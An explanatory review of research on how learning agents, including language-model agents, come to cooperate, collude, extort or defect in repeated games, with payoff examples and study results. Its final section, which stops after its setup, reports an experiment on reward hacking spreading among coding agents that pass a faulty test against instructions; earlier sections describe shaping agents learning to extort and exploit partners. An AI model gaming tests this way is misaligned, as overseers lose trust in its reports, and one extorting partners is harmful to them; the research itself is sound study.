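Many earlier simulations of cooperating Q-learners let exploration fade, and critics suspected that the fading produced the cooperation. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few independent learners that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to batteries, and the learners quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration, with agents keeping prices high because they have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, give further evidence for this explanation.

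This could happen to a memoryless agent in the running example. Suppose the agent cares only about the current round, rates cooperating at 0.8, and still rates defecting at 0.1, from a time when its partner also defected. The partner now cooperates, so each trial of defection earns 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs 15 trials before it rates defecting higher than cooperating. That takes about 300 rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1, and about 30,000 at 0.001. If exploration fades quickly enough, the agent never completes those trials and keeps cooperating.

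*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) traces the outdated ratings to simultaneous experiments. Agents first learn what an action is worth while the others are also acting at random, and these early ratings persist as everyone's exploration declines. Lambin found high prices even in a memoryless version of a well-known pricing experiment, where agents can't punish each other. But in the simpler market simulated in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), memoryless and impatient agents learned to compete if they explored at random, even though exploration faded. Patient agents with memory kept prices high and punished defections. In that study, high prices among agents that could not collude came from starting ratings set far too high. Both results may be correct, because the two studies looked at different markets.

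In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, exploration never fades. With ε = 0.1, each agent tries its lower-rated action about ten million times per run. In the settled cases, cooperation came to dominate even when both agents started with the ratings of constant defectors. Q-learners with memory can therefore cooperate without fading exploration, which answers part of the objection. This doesn't show that the earlier pricing experiments found genuine collusion, because their agents chose among many prices and often stopped exploring.

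Meylahn and Schäfer also say that their result isn't yet evidence of algorithmic collusion, which would require showing that firms have a reason to use such agents. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) addresses part of this question by letting two owners choose their agents' exploration rates before the agents meet. Collusion emerges in equilibrium, although owners can soften it by choosing exploration rates strategically. If one agent never explores and the other does, no collusion develops.

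### When exploration promotes cooperation

More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain for Meylahn and Schäfer's agents. However, in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case where moderate exploration makes cooperation easier to sustain. In a stochastic game, the agents' actions can change the state of their environment.

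Exploration has a different form in this paper. Each agent prefers actions with higher values but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the exploration strength η sets the size of the bonus. For two actions, let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and let D be how much more it expects to earn in the long run by cooperating than by defecting. With time measured in suitable units, learning follows

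dz/dt = D − ηz.

The second term pulls the agent back toward choosing each action half the time. It makes an action's past advantages lose their influence over a time of about 1/η, so the agent can keep a strong preference for an action only if that action remains better. Without this term, past advantages would accumulate without fading.

The test game starts in a prosperous state, where an agent can pay 1 to give its partner 5. Any defection moves both agents to a degraded state, where they earn nothing and have a 5% chance of recovery per round. The agents see the state of the environment but can't remember past actions. At a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's equations give these outcomes for two agents that start out equally cooperative:

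| Exploration strength η | How often each agent learns to cooperate in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost always if both start above about 47%, otherwise about 13% of the time |
| 1.5 | Almost always, from any start |
| 3 | Almost always if both start above about 82%, otherwise about 52% of the time |
| 5.5 | About 51% of the time, from any start |

Moderate exploration removes the trap of mutual defection because defecting never has a large advantage in this game: it saves an agent at most 1, the cost of cooperating. That is enough to sustain a strong preference for defecting when η = 0.5, but when η = 1.5 an agent still cooperates at least 34% of the time. If its partner does the same, the environment is more likely to stay prosperous, which makes cooperating more attractive and raises each agent's best cooperation rate to about 41%. If both cooperate 41% of the time, the best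 rate rises to 45%, and so on until both cooperate almost always. Much stronger exploration also prevents agents from forming a firm preference for cooperating.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies model different kinds of exploration. An ε-greedy agent tries its lower-rated action equally often whether the mistake is minor or disastrous. The agents of Geng and colleagues explore mainly when the two actions have similar values. Once both agents cooperate in the stochastic game, cooperating is worth about 24 more than defecting, and at η = 1.5 they defect less than once in a million rounds. Their exploration helps them leave defection and then almost stops. If they defected in 5% of rounds regardless of the actions' values, as ε-greedy agents do at ε = 0.1, they would keep sending the environment into its degraded state.

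The two results are also about different things. Geng and colleagues' result is about the size of a basin of attraction, while Meylahn and Schäfer's is about how long agents remain in one. Geng and colleagues average out chance, as Barfuss and colleagues did for the public goods game, so exploration changes where learning leads without adding noise, and an agent that reaches cooperation stays there. In Meylahn and Schäfer's model, exploration creates the noise that eventually drives agents out of every equilibrium.

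Exploration made learning more predictable in another game that Geng and colleagues studied, a version of Matching Pennies in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Without exploration, patient agents learned chaotically, so runs that started with almost identical strategies ended up behaving completely differently. At η = 0.1, ten runs with different starting strategies all converged to the same strategies.

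Neither ε nor η carries over directly to a purchasing agent built on a language model. The randomness in such an agent usually applies to each word or word fragment it produces. Geng and colleagues point out that increasing this randomness may disrupt the agent's current course of action rather than lead it to try a different coherent one. Slightly rewording an email to a supplier doesn't test defection, so to measure how much the agent explores, its owner would have to look at how often it varies its forecasts, offers and concessions.

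## How do agents learn to cooperate by influencing each other's learning?

Retaliating against a defection usually leaves an agent worse off at first, and benefits it only if the partner changes its behaviour as a result. The learners described so far adjust to their partner's current strategy, but their updates don't account for how their own strategy will change their partner's. A learning-aware agent accounts for this effect. Researchers call attempts to steer what a partner learns "opponent shaping". For example, if the regular supplier delivers late, the manufacturer's agent might give some orders to a more expensive supplier so that the regular supplier's next update makes punctual delivery more likely.

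### Why independent learners often end up defecting

Wolfe and Plotkin give a condition for when a selfish learner becomes more cooperative. They study reactive strategies, which consist of the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly an agent reciprocates. In a donation game, a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner receives b. Each additional act of cooperation brings back b · r on average, where r is the partner's reciprocity. A learner that always moves its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest therefore increases both p and q if its partner's r is above c/b, and lowers both if it is below.

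The running example has a similar threshold. Over a long game against a partner with a reactive strategy, always cooperating earns an average of 0.8p and always defecting earns an average of 0.1 + 0.9q. If q is 0.5, cooperating is better only if p is above about 0.69. Only about a third of randomly chosen partners reward cooperation enough to make it the better choice. Against the others, an agent learns to cooperate less after either action. Its own reciprocity eventually shrinks too, so its partner has less reason to cooperate.

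An agent could break this spiral by becoming more reciprocal, because its partner would then learn to cooperate. But an agent that treats its partner's strategy as fixed doesn't account for this benefit when it updates its own strategy.

### Predicting the other agent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added the missing effect to the learning rule. Their method is known as LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected discounted payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of their strategies. A naive learner changes its parameters by δ∇₁V₁, where the gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how much V₁ rises with each parameter in θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take such a naive step, η∇₂V₂, and tries to maximize its own payoff after that step. This gives the update

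change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

- δ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's step.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters change.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 2's learning step changes when agent 1 alters its own parameters.
- The product of the last two, summed over agent 2's parameters, rewards agent 1 for making agent 2 learn something that benefits agent 1.

In the running example, suppose both agents cooperate half the time whatever the other does. If agent 1 cooperates slightly more often after its partner has cooperated, its reciprocity r rises. This causes an immediate loss of 0.075 per unit of r, so a naive learner would lower r. But the partner's cooperation is worth 0.85 to agent 1, and each unit of r increases the partner's incentive to cooperate by 0.8. LOLA's additional term is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 × η = 0.68η. With η = 0.2 this is 0.136, which is larger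 than the loss, so the LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each agent −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, naive pairs averaged −1.98 a round and LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. These agents could read each other's parameters exactly. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that agents with such access picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from their partner's behaviour. An agent that picked up coins indiscriminately would score 50%.

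The study also tested whether owners would gain by switching their agents' learning rules. Against a LOLA agent, a naive learner averaged −1.54 and a second LOLA agent averaged −1.04. An agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA and tried to shape its learning averaged −1.17. An owner would therefore not gain by switching from LOLA to either alternative. But in a learning equilibrium, no owner can gain by switching to any other rule, and later work found a rule that exploits LOLA.

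### When both agents try to shape each other

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the harm this can cause with two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem. They push with forces x and y and want to minimize the losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if they work against each other. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, which gives each a loss of 0 if they push equally hard. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects a naive partner to give way, but when both riders use LOLA, neither gives way. With a predicted learning step of 0.1, the paper's equations give x + y ≈ 1.33 for two LOLA riders, and a loss of about 0.44 each if they push equally hard.

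Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with a more cautious update or when the agents are close to a point where naive learning would stop. They proved that agents who start near a stable point of this kind converge to it if their learning steps are small enough. This guarantee is only local, and it applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method finds tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA does.

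In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) removed the false assumption by training two update rules until each was the right response to the other. They proved that even such consistent rules can push agents away from stable points, so the false assumption can't fully explain this. Their agents came close to the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but did not learn tit-for-tat.

All these methods look only a short way ahead and need to know how the partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats many updates as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a strategy for a whole episode. The partner updates its own strategy after each episode. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most in total over 100 updates, without being told how its partner learns. In simple games such as the prisoner's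 dilemma, it can see the strategy its partner used in the last episode, while in the Coin Game it works from a record of past play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the approach for more complex games.

Lu and colleagues' agents learned to exploit both naive learners and LOLA agents. They also learned to reciprocate with each other, but only if their training started against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other shaping agents.

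### What extortion is

These agents learned to extort naive learners, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner ensures that its gains over mutual defection are a fixed multiple of its partner's gains. The partner can still improve its own payoff by cooperating more, but the extortioner's payoff then rises by more.

Here is an extortion strategy for the running example with a multiple of three. After mutual cooperation, the agent cooperates with probability 0.65. After a round in which only one of the two cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.30. After mutual defection, it always defects. Over a long game, the average payoffs are:

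| Partner cooperates | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In half of all rounds, at random | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Always | 0.37 | 0.91 |

A partner that learns only from its own payoff moves down the table and ends up cooperating unconditionally. It earns more than it would by defecting, but less than half of the 0.8 from mutual cooperation. If both agents play the fixed strategy, they sooner or later defect in the same round and get 0.1 each from then on.

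### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Two extortioners that keep learning can escape this outcome. Each rewards the other for cooperating more, so both learn to cooperate more. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, observed this in a prisoner's dilemma with memory-one strategies. Their learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive learners, even when starting from pure defection. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

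Training against a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also led to cooperation. In such a group, mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that always defects could earn more by shaping the naive learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. These agents update their parameters only after a long series of episodes, so they never see each other learn during the series and cannot discover that shaping works.

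This also explains why two LOLA agents cooperate if they predict only a few of their partner's learning steps, but not if they predict many. With few steps, the predicted partner still resembles the real one, a shaping agent that resists extortion. After 20 predicted steps, it resembles a naive learner that has given in to extortion. The agents then try to extort each other, and both do badly. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of the resulting strategies, which extorted the learner.

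They also found that shaping depends on giving each action the right credit. Suppose a naive partner updates after a batch of 100 games. An action in one game then has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update affects all 100 games in the next batch. When the learning rule did not account for this, agents based on neural networks went back to defecting.

### Cooperation from adapting within a game

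Weis and colleagues asked whether naive learners are needed. Agents built on sequence models can adapt to a partner within a single game, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent might both adapt quickly within a game, as a naive learner does, and learn to shape others through slower changes to its weights.

In their experiment, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's actions.

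The researchers trained small recurrent networks with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the paper introduces, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 further rounds and estimate each action's value Q. It then sets

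new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × Q).

If an action is worth 10 more than the alternative, its odds rise by about 11%. After 20,000 games, the network trains again on all the games so far, and the process repeats for 30 phases. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

Weis and colleagues then examined the steps that they believe lead to this result:

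1. They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapts.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, at first within a game and then, as the weights changed, from one game to the next.

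In the full experiment, these steps happen together. The fixed strategies force agents to keep adapting, their adaptation makes extortion possible, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation.

Two changes to the set-up prevented cooperation. When the agents were told what kind of partner they faced, and the probabilities of its strategy if that strategy was fixed, they learned to defect against each other. This is probably because an agent with this information can keep a separate strategy for other learners and no longer has to test how its partner reacts. The agents also ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. For PPI, the effect of this second change is harder to isolate, because the researchers also pretrained the agents on random actions instead of games between random fixed strategies.

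### Would this cooperation last?

Agents that cooperate at the end of training may stop if the conditions that produced their cooperation change, for example if the fixed strategies leave the training pool. Weis and colleagues found that agents defected when these strategies were absent from the start, but did not try removing them after cooperation had formed. The closest test is the third step of their analysis, in which the two extortioners trained without any fixed strategies. The PPI pairs became cooperative. The A2C pairs did too at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on which of five random seeds they used. This suggests that varied partners may be necessary for maintaining cooperation as well as for starting it, although the researchers attribute the relapses to unstable training.

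One side might also stop learning. The second step shows that a frozen agent that still adapts within each game can be extorted by one that keeps training. However, that frozen agent had only played against fixed strategies. Nobody froze one of the cooperative agents from the mixed pool and trained a new partner against it, which would also have tested how these agents cope with a new kind of opponent. In practice, if the manufacturer approves one version of its purchasing agent and locks the weights while the supplier continues to train, the supplier's agent may learn to exploit how the purchasing agent adapts during a negotiation.

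The paper's theory does not settle the question either. It defines a predictive equilibrium for PPI agents as a state in which no agent could predict the games better, given the behaviour that everyone's predictions produce. Weis and colleagues proved that a local version of this equilibrium exists under standard technical assumptions, but not that the agents reach it or that it is cooperative. Even at a predictive equilibrium, predictions need to be right only about situations that actually occur. An agent could therefore keep cooperating because it wrongly expects a severe punishment for defecting, and stop once it tries defecting and learns otherwise.

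### Can language models shape each other?

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model Google released in 2024. Two copies played repeated games, choosing each action by answering with a single letter. One copy, the naive learner, saw the rules and the result of the last round, and updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far, and updated its weights only after five episodes, to maximize its total reward over all of them. It could therefore learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its partner's play in the next.

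| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded more for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while, and then slowly reduced it further as its partner kept cooperating. The partner ended up with a payoff of 0.10, although it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. This is worse for the partner than extortion in the strict sense, where giving in is better than mutual defection. The partner was also not playing a best response, so the arrangement might not last if the partner explored more. The shaper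 did about as well against partners that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if both take part. Pairs of naive learners usually hunted hares instead, while the shaper reliably got its partner to hunt the stag. In the last game in the table, the researchers changed only the shaper's reward, and its partner learned to cooperate under the original payoffs. An owner's choice of reward for its agent can therefore determine whether shaping exploits the partner or benefits both.

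Garcia Segura and colleagues paired each shaper with a naive learner, so their results don't show whether two language models that shape each other would learn to cooperate. They also point out that agents able to negotiate in ordinary language might influence each other quite differently from agents restricted to single letters. This kind of influence works only if the partner's weights change in response to the shaper's behaviour, so it would not affect a deployed model with fixed weights, except through what the model learns in context.

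### Cooperation without deliberate influence

In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated population, agents learned to cooperate when their learning speeds varied enough, even though none of them tried to influence the others. They learned to cooperate because of what the slow learners kept.

At first almost every agent becomes less forgiving, and fast learners also stop returning cooperation. Slow learners change later, when most of their partners already defect, so they rarely meet cooperation and have little reason to change how they respond to it. In a population of pure defectors with a 0.1% error rate, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as the probability of returning cooperation. Slow learners therefore become unforgiving but still return cooperation. If there are enough of them, agents do better by cooperating with them, and the whole population becomes more reciprocal and then more forgiving.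 It ends up close to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a share 1 − c/b of defections (half in the main simulations).

Once forgiveness had collapsed, cooperation depended on how many reciprocators remained. Giving all agents the same low learning speed at that point did not prevent cooperation, and introducing varied speeds did not produce it in a population that had learned at a uniform speed.

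A change in a single agent can destabilize a population that plays generous tit-for-tat. At exactly this level of forgiveness, an agent's payoff no longer depends on its own strategy, so nothing immediately pulls a disturbed population back. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed such populations in 500 simulations for each type of learning. Reciprocity always recovered, after a delay, in populations with varied learning speeds, but never in those with uniform speeds.

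This route to cooperation requires a population. Small random errors in the updates also led a uniform population to something close to generous tit-for-tat, but two agents learning only from each other still ended up defecting. One manufacturer's agent and one supplier's agent would also be learning only from each other. The model also allows only reactive strategies, and Wolfe and Plotkin caution that the outcome may change if agents can learn other memory-one strategies, including extortionate ones.

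## Do language-model agents keep cooperating over many rounds?

Agents built on language models start with what they learned in training, rather than with an empty table of ratings. Their weights usually stay fixed once they are deployed, so only the text they receive changes from one round to the next, such as the record of past rounds, their own notes or the work of other agents. Those changes can be enough to make a cooperative agent defect, because the same model may respond very differently to different records.

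In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas. They prompted each model to maximize its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The public goods game has three agents and multiplies their common pool by 1.5, so an agent gets back only half of what it contributes. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so a seller always earns more by undercutting the other by one than by matching its price. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with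 a second agent, which decides whether to share the returns.

When the models played these games only once, almost all of them defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game.

### How four mechanisms change the payoff from defecting

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. All four leave the agents free to defect but can make defecting unprofitable.

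Under repetition, the same agents meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds. In the running example, an agent that defects once gains 0.2. If its partner then defects for as long as the defection stays visible, the agent loses 0.7 per round for at least three rounds. Discounted by the probability of reaching each round, the loss over three rounds is 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 1.37.

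Under the reputation mechanism, each agent gets a randomly chosen partner every round, who sees the agent's recent record. Defecting can reduce an agent's payoff as much as it does under repetition, but only if strangers punish it. In one version, agents see only their partner's own past rounds. In the other, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps them tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

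Mediation works within a single round. Agents can delegate their choice to a mediator that follows a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and each gets 0.8. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf, so the other agent gets 0.1 at most. An agent never earns less by delegating than by acting alone.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose each agent that cooperates receives 0.3 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 0.8. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.7, and one that cooperates against a defector gets 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would get from mutual defection. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 0.2 has this effect.

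| Mechanism | Net gain from one defection in the running example | What the deterrent depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | – |
| Repetition | −1.17 or worse | The partner retaliates while it can see the defection |
| Reputation | −1.17 or worse | Later partners read the record and retaliate |
| Mediation | −0.70 | The other agent delegates |
| Contract with a payment of 0.3 | −0.10 | Both agents accept the contract and somebody enforces it |

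Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this result assumes that the game is likely enough to continue. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium under all four. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work much better than another.

### How much each mechanism helped

In practice the differences were large. Each model played against itself and every other model, with three runs per combination. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted for one. Payoffs in this table are scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

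| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, wider record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
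| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

These numbers are payoffs, not rates of cooperation. In this prisoner's dilemma, a pair scores 0.5 if both agents cooperate in half of the rounds and both defect in the rest. It also scores 0.5 if one agent exploits the other in every round.

Much of contracts' lead comes from the public goods game. In a group of three, an agent can't withhold its contribution from a free rider without also hurting the third agent, but a contract can charge only the free rider. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even though a well-designed mediator would have made delegating safe.

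The score for repetition is a weak measure of whether cooperation lasts. The games ran for 15 rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the probability of reaching it. The first three rounds therefore make up about half of the score, so it largely reflects how quickly agents begin to cooperate. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

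### When partners change

The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when agents got a new partner every round instead of keeping the same one. It fell further, to 0.23, when they also saw the wider record, which in theory should have made cooperation easier to sustain.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which weakens the incentive to build a good record.

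Making future rounds more likely didn't help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with the partner's record only, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 when the probability of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A higher discount factor should raise the score, so the drop suggests that the models' choices did not depend on future punishment in the way the equilibrium requires. With a regular partner, the same change made little difference.

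Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) changed the setting as well as the partners in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They report on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents by writing the code around a language model, including its memory and prompts. The agents then had to cooperate in situations the teams hadn't seen in advance. They haggled over fruit, organized a strike or negotiated an alliance between villages in ordinary language.

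The contest included two kinds of test that resemble the definitions of evolutionary stability. In "resident" tests, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating alongside a few agents with a different strategy. In "visitor" tests, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

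Every team had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, so these scores can't be applied to current models. Several teams did markedly better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, and this finding may be more durable. Agents tuned to cooperate with familiar partners can look more cooperative than they are.

### Does selection remove the cooperators?

Owners tend to drop models that earn little, which could favour those that exploit others. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that started with equal shares of all six models. In each of 1,000 steps, the shares changed according to

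new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × average payoff).

This has the same form as the learning equation of Barfuss and colleagues, with models in place of actions. If one model's payoff stayed 0.01 above another's, the ratio of its share to the other's would grow 2.7-fold over the run.

Selection increased cooperation when the game included a mechanism to support it. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism. Defecting was advantageous only while there were enough partners to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest as the mix of models changed.

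But no model learned anything in this simulation. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the changing shares from payoffs they had already measured, so selection could only change the mix of six fixed ways of playing. An owner could train a new agent to exploit the survivors, as the shaping agents in earlier experiments learned to exploit naive learners. Tewolde and colleagues list purpose-built agents as an open question. They also left reputation out of the simulation because its payoffs don't come from fixed pairings of models, so it is unknown whether selection would improve results under reputation, the weakest mechanism.

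### Longer games and longer memories

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. At one order per working day, 500 rounds between the purchasing agents would take almost two years. The researchers used seven open models and four games similar to those in CoopEval. They told the agents that each round would probably be followed by another, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

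Seeing more of the past often reduced cooperation. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time at every memory length Liu and colleagues compared. In the other 18, cooperation tended to be highest with a short memory and to decline as the memory grew. These are some of the sharpest declines:

| Model and game | Cooperation with the last 2 rounds visible | With the last 80 visible |
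|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 83% | 46% |

Agents with a long memory keep seeing old defections. Suppose each of two agents defects by chance in 1% of rounds. A record of the last two rounds then contains at least one defection about 4% of the time, and a record of the last 80 rounds about 80% of the time. If agents defect whenever they see a defection in the record, they add new ones to it and may never return to cooperation. Grim-trigger players have the same problem.

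Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in the trust game by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the content of the record mattered more than its length. When an agent with a memory of two rounds played one with a memory of 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less.

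Reasoning step by step often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it first wrote out its reasoning. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which the training examples didn't cover. But 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. These games were also played against copies of the model, so they can't show whether a defector could exploit it.

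This fine-tuning happened once, before play began. During the 500 rounds, the agents adapted only through the record in their prompts. In the shaping experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the two language models updated their weights between episodes, but each episode lasted only 20 rounds.

### Paying now to learn about a partner

To decide whether to trust a partner, an agent may have to accept a small loss now to get information that helps it later. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on this in October 2026. In each of 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions about a simulated partner, such as whether to rely on it, check its work or help it improve. The rules and probabilities are known, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

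In 50 of the scenarios, the agent completes three jobs with partners whose reliability is unknown but doesn't change. In 15 of these, the cheapest first step is not the best one over all three jobs. One example involves two advisers who each suggest a shipping route:

| First step | Expected cost of the first job | Expected cost of the next two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both routes | 1.837 | 7.445 | 9.282 |
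| Use only one adviser's route | 1.860 | 6.821 | 8.681 |

Reserving both routes saves 0.023 on the first job, but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. If it uses a single route, it learns whether that adviser can be trusted, which reduces the expected cost of the next two jobs by 0.624, about 27 times the 0.023 it gave up.

| Model | Best first step over three jobs | Cheapest first step |
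|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 15 |

Chu and Huang report that every wrong first choice was the short-sighted one. Seven replies from DeepSeek and Qwen are counted in neither column, apparently because they contained no readable choice.

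In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the worthwhile information every time it was offered as an explicit check, but never chose the way of dividing the work that would have revealed the same kind of information. It also bought unnecessary checks, testing its partner in 29 of 32 other scenarios where the best choice was not to test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score shows that current models can make this trade-off. But the simulated partners follow fixed rules and have no interests of their own. A model that judges their reliability well might still fail to sustain cooperation with a partner that adapts to it. Three decisions are also too few to show whether the model would keep judging well over a long relationship.

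### When one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in November 2026. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test.

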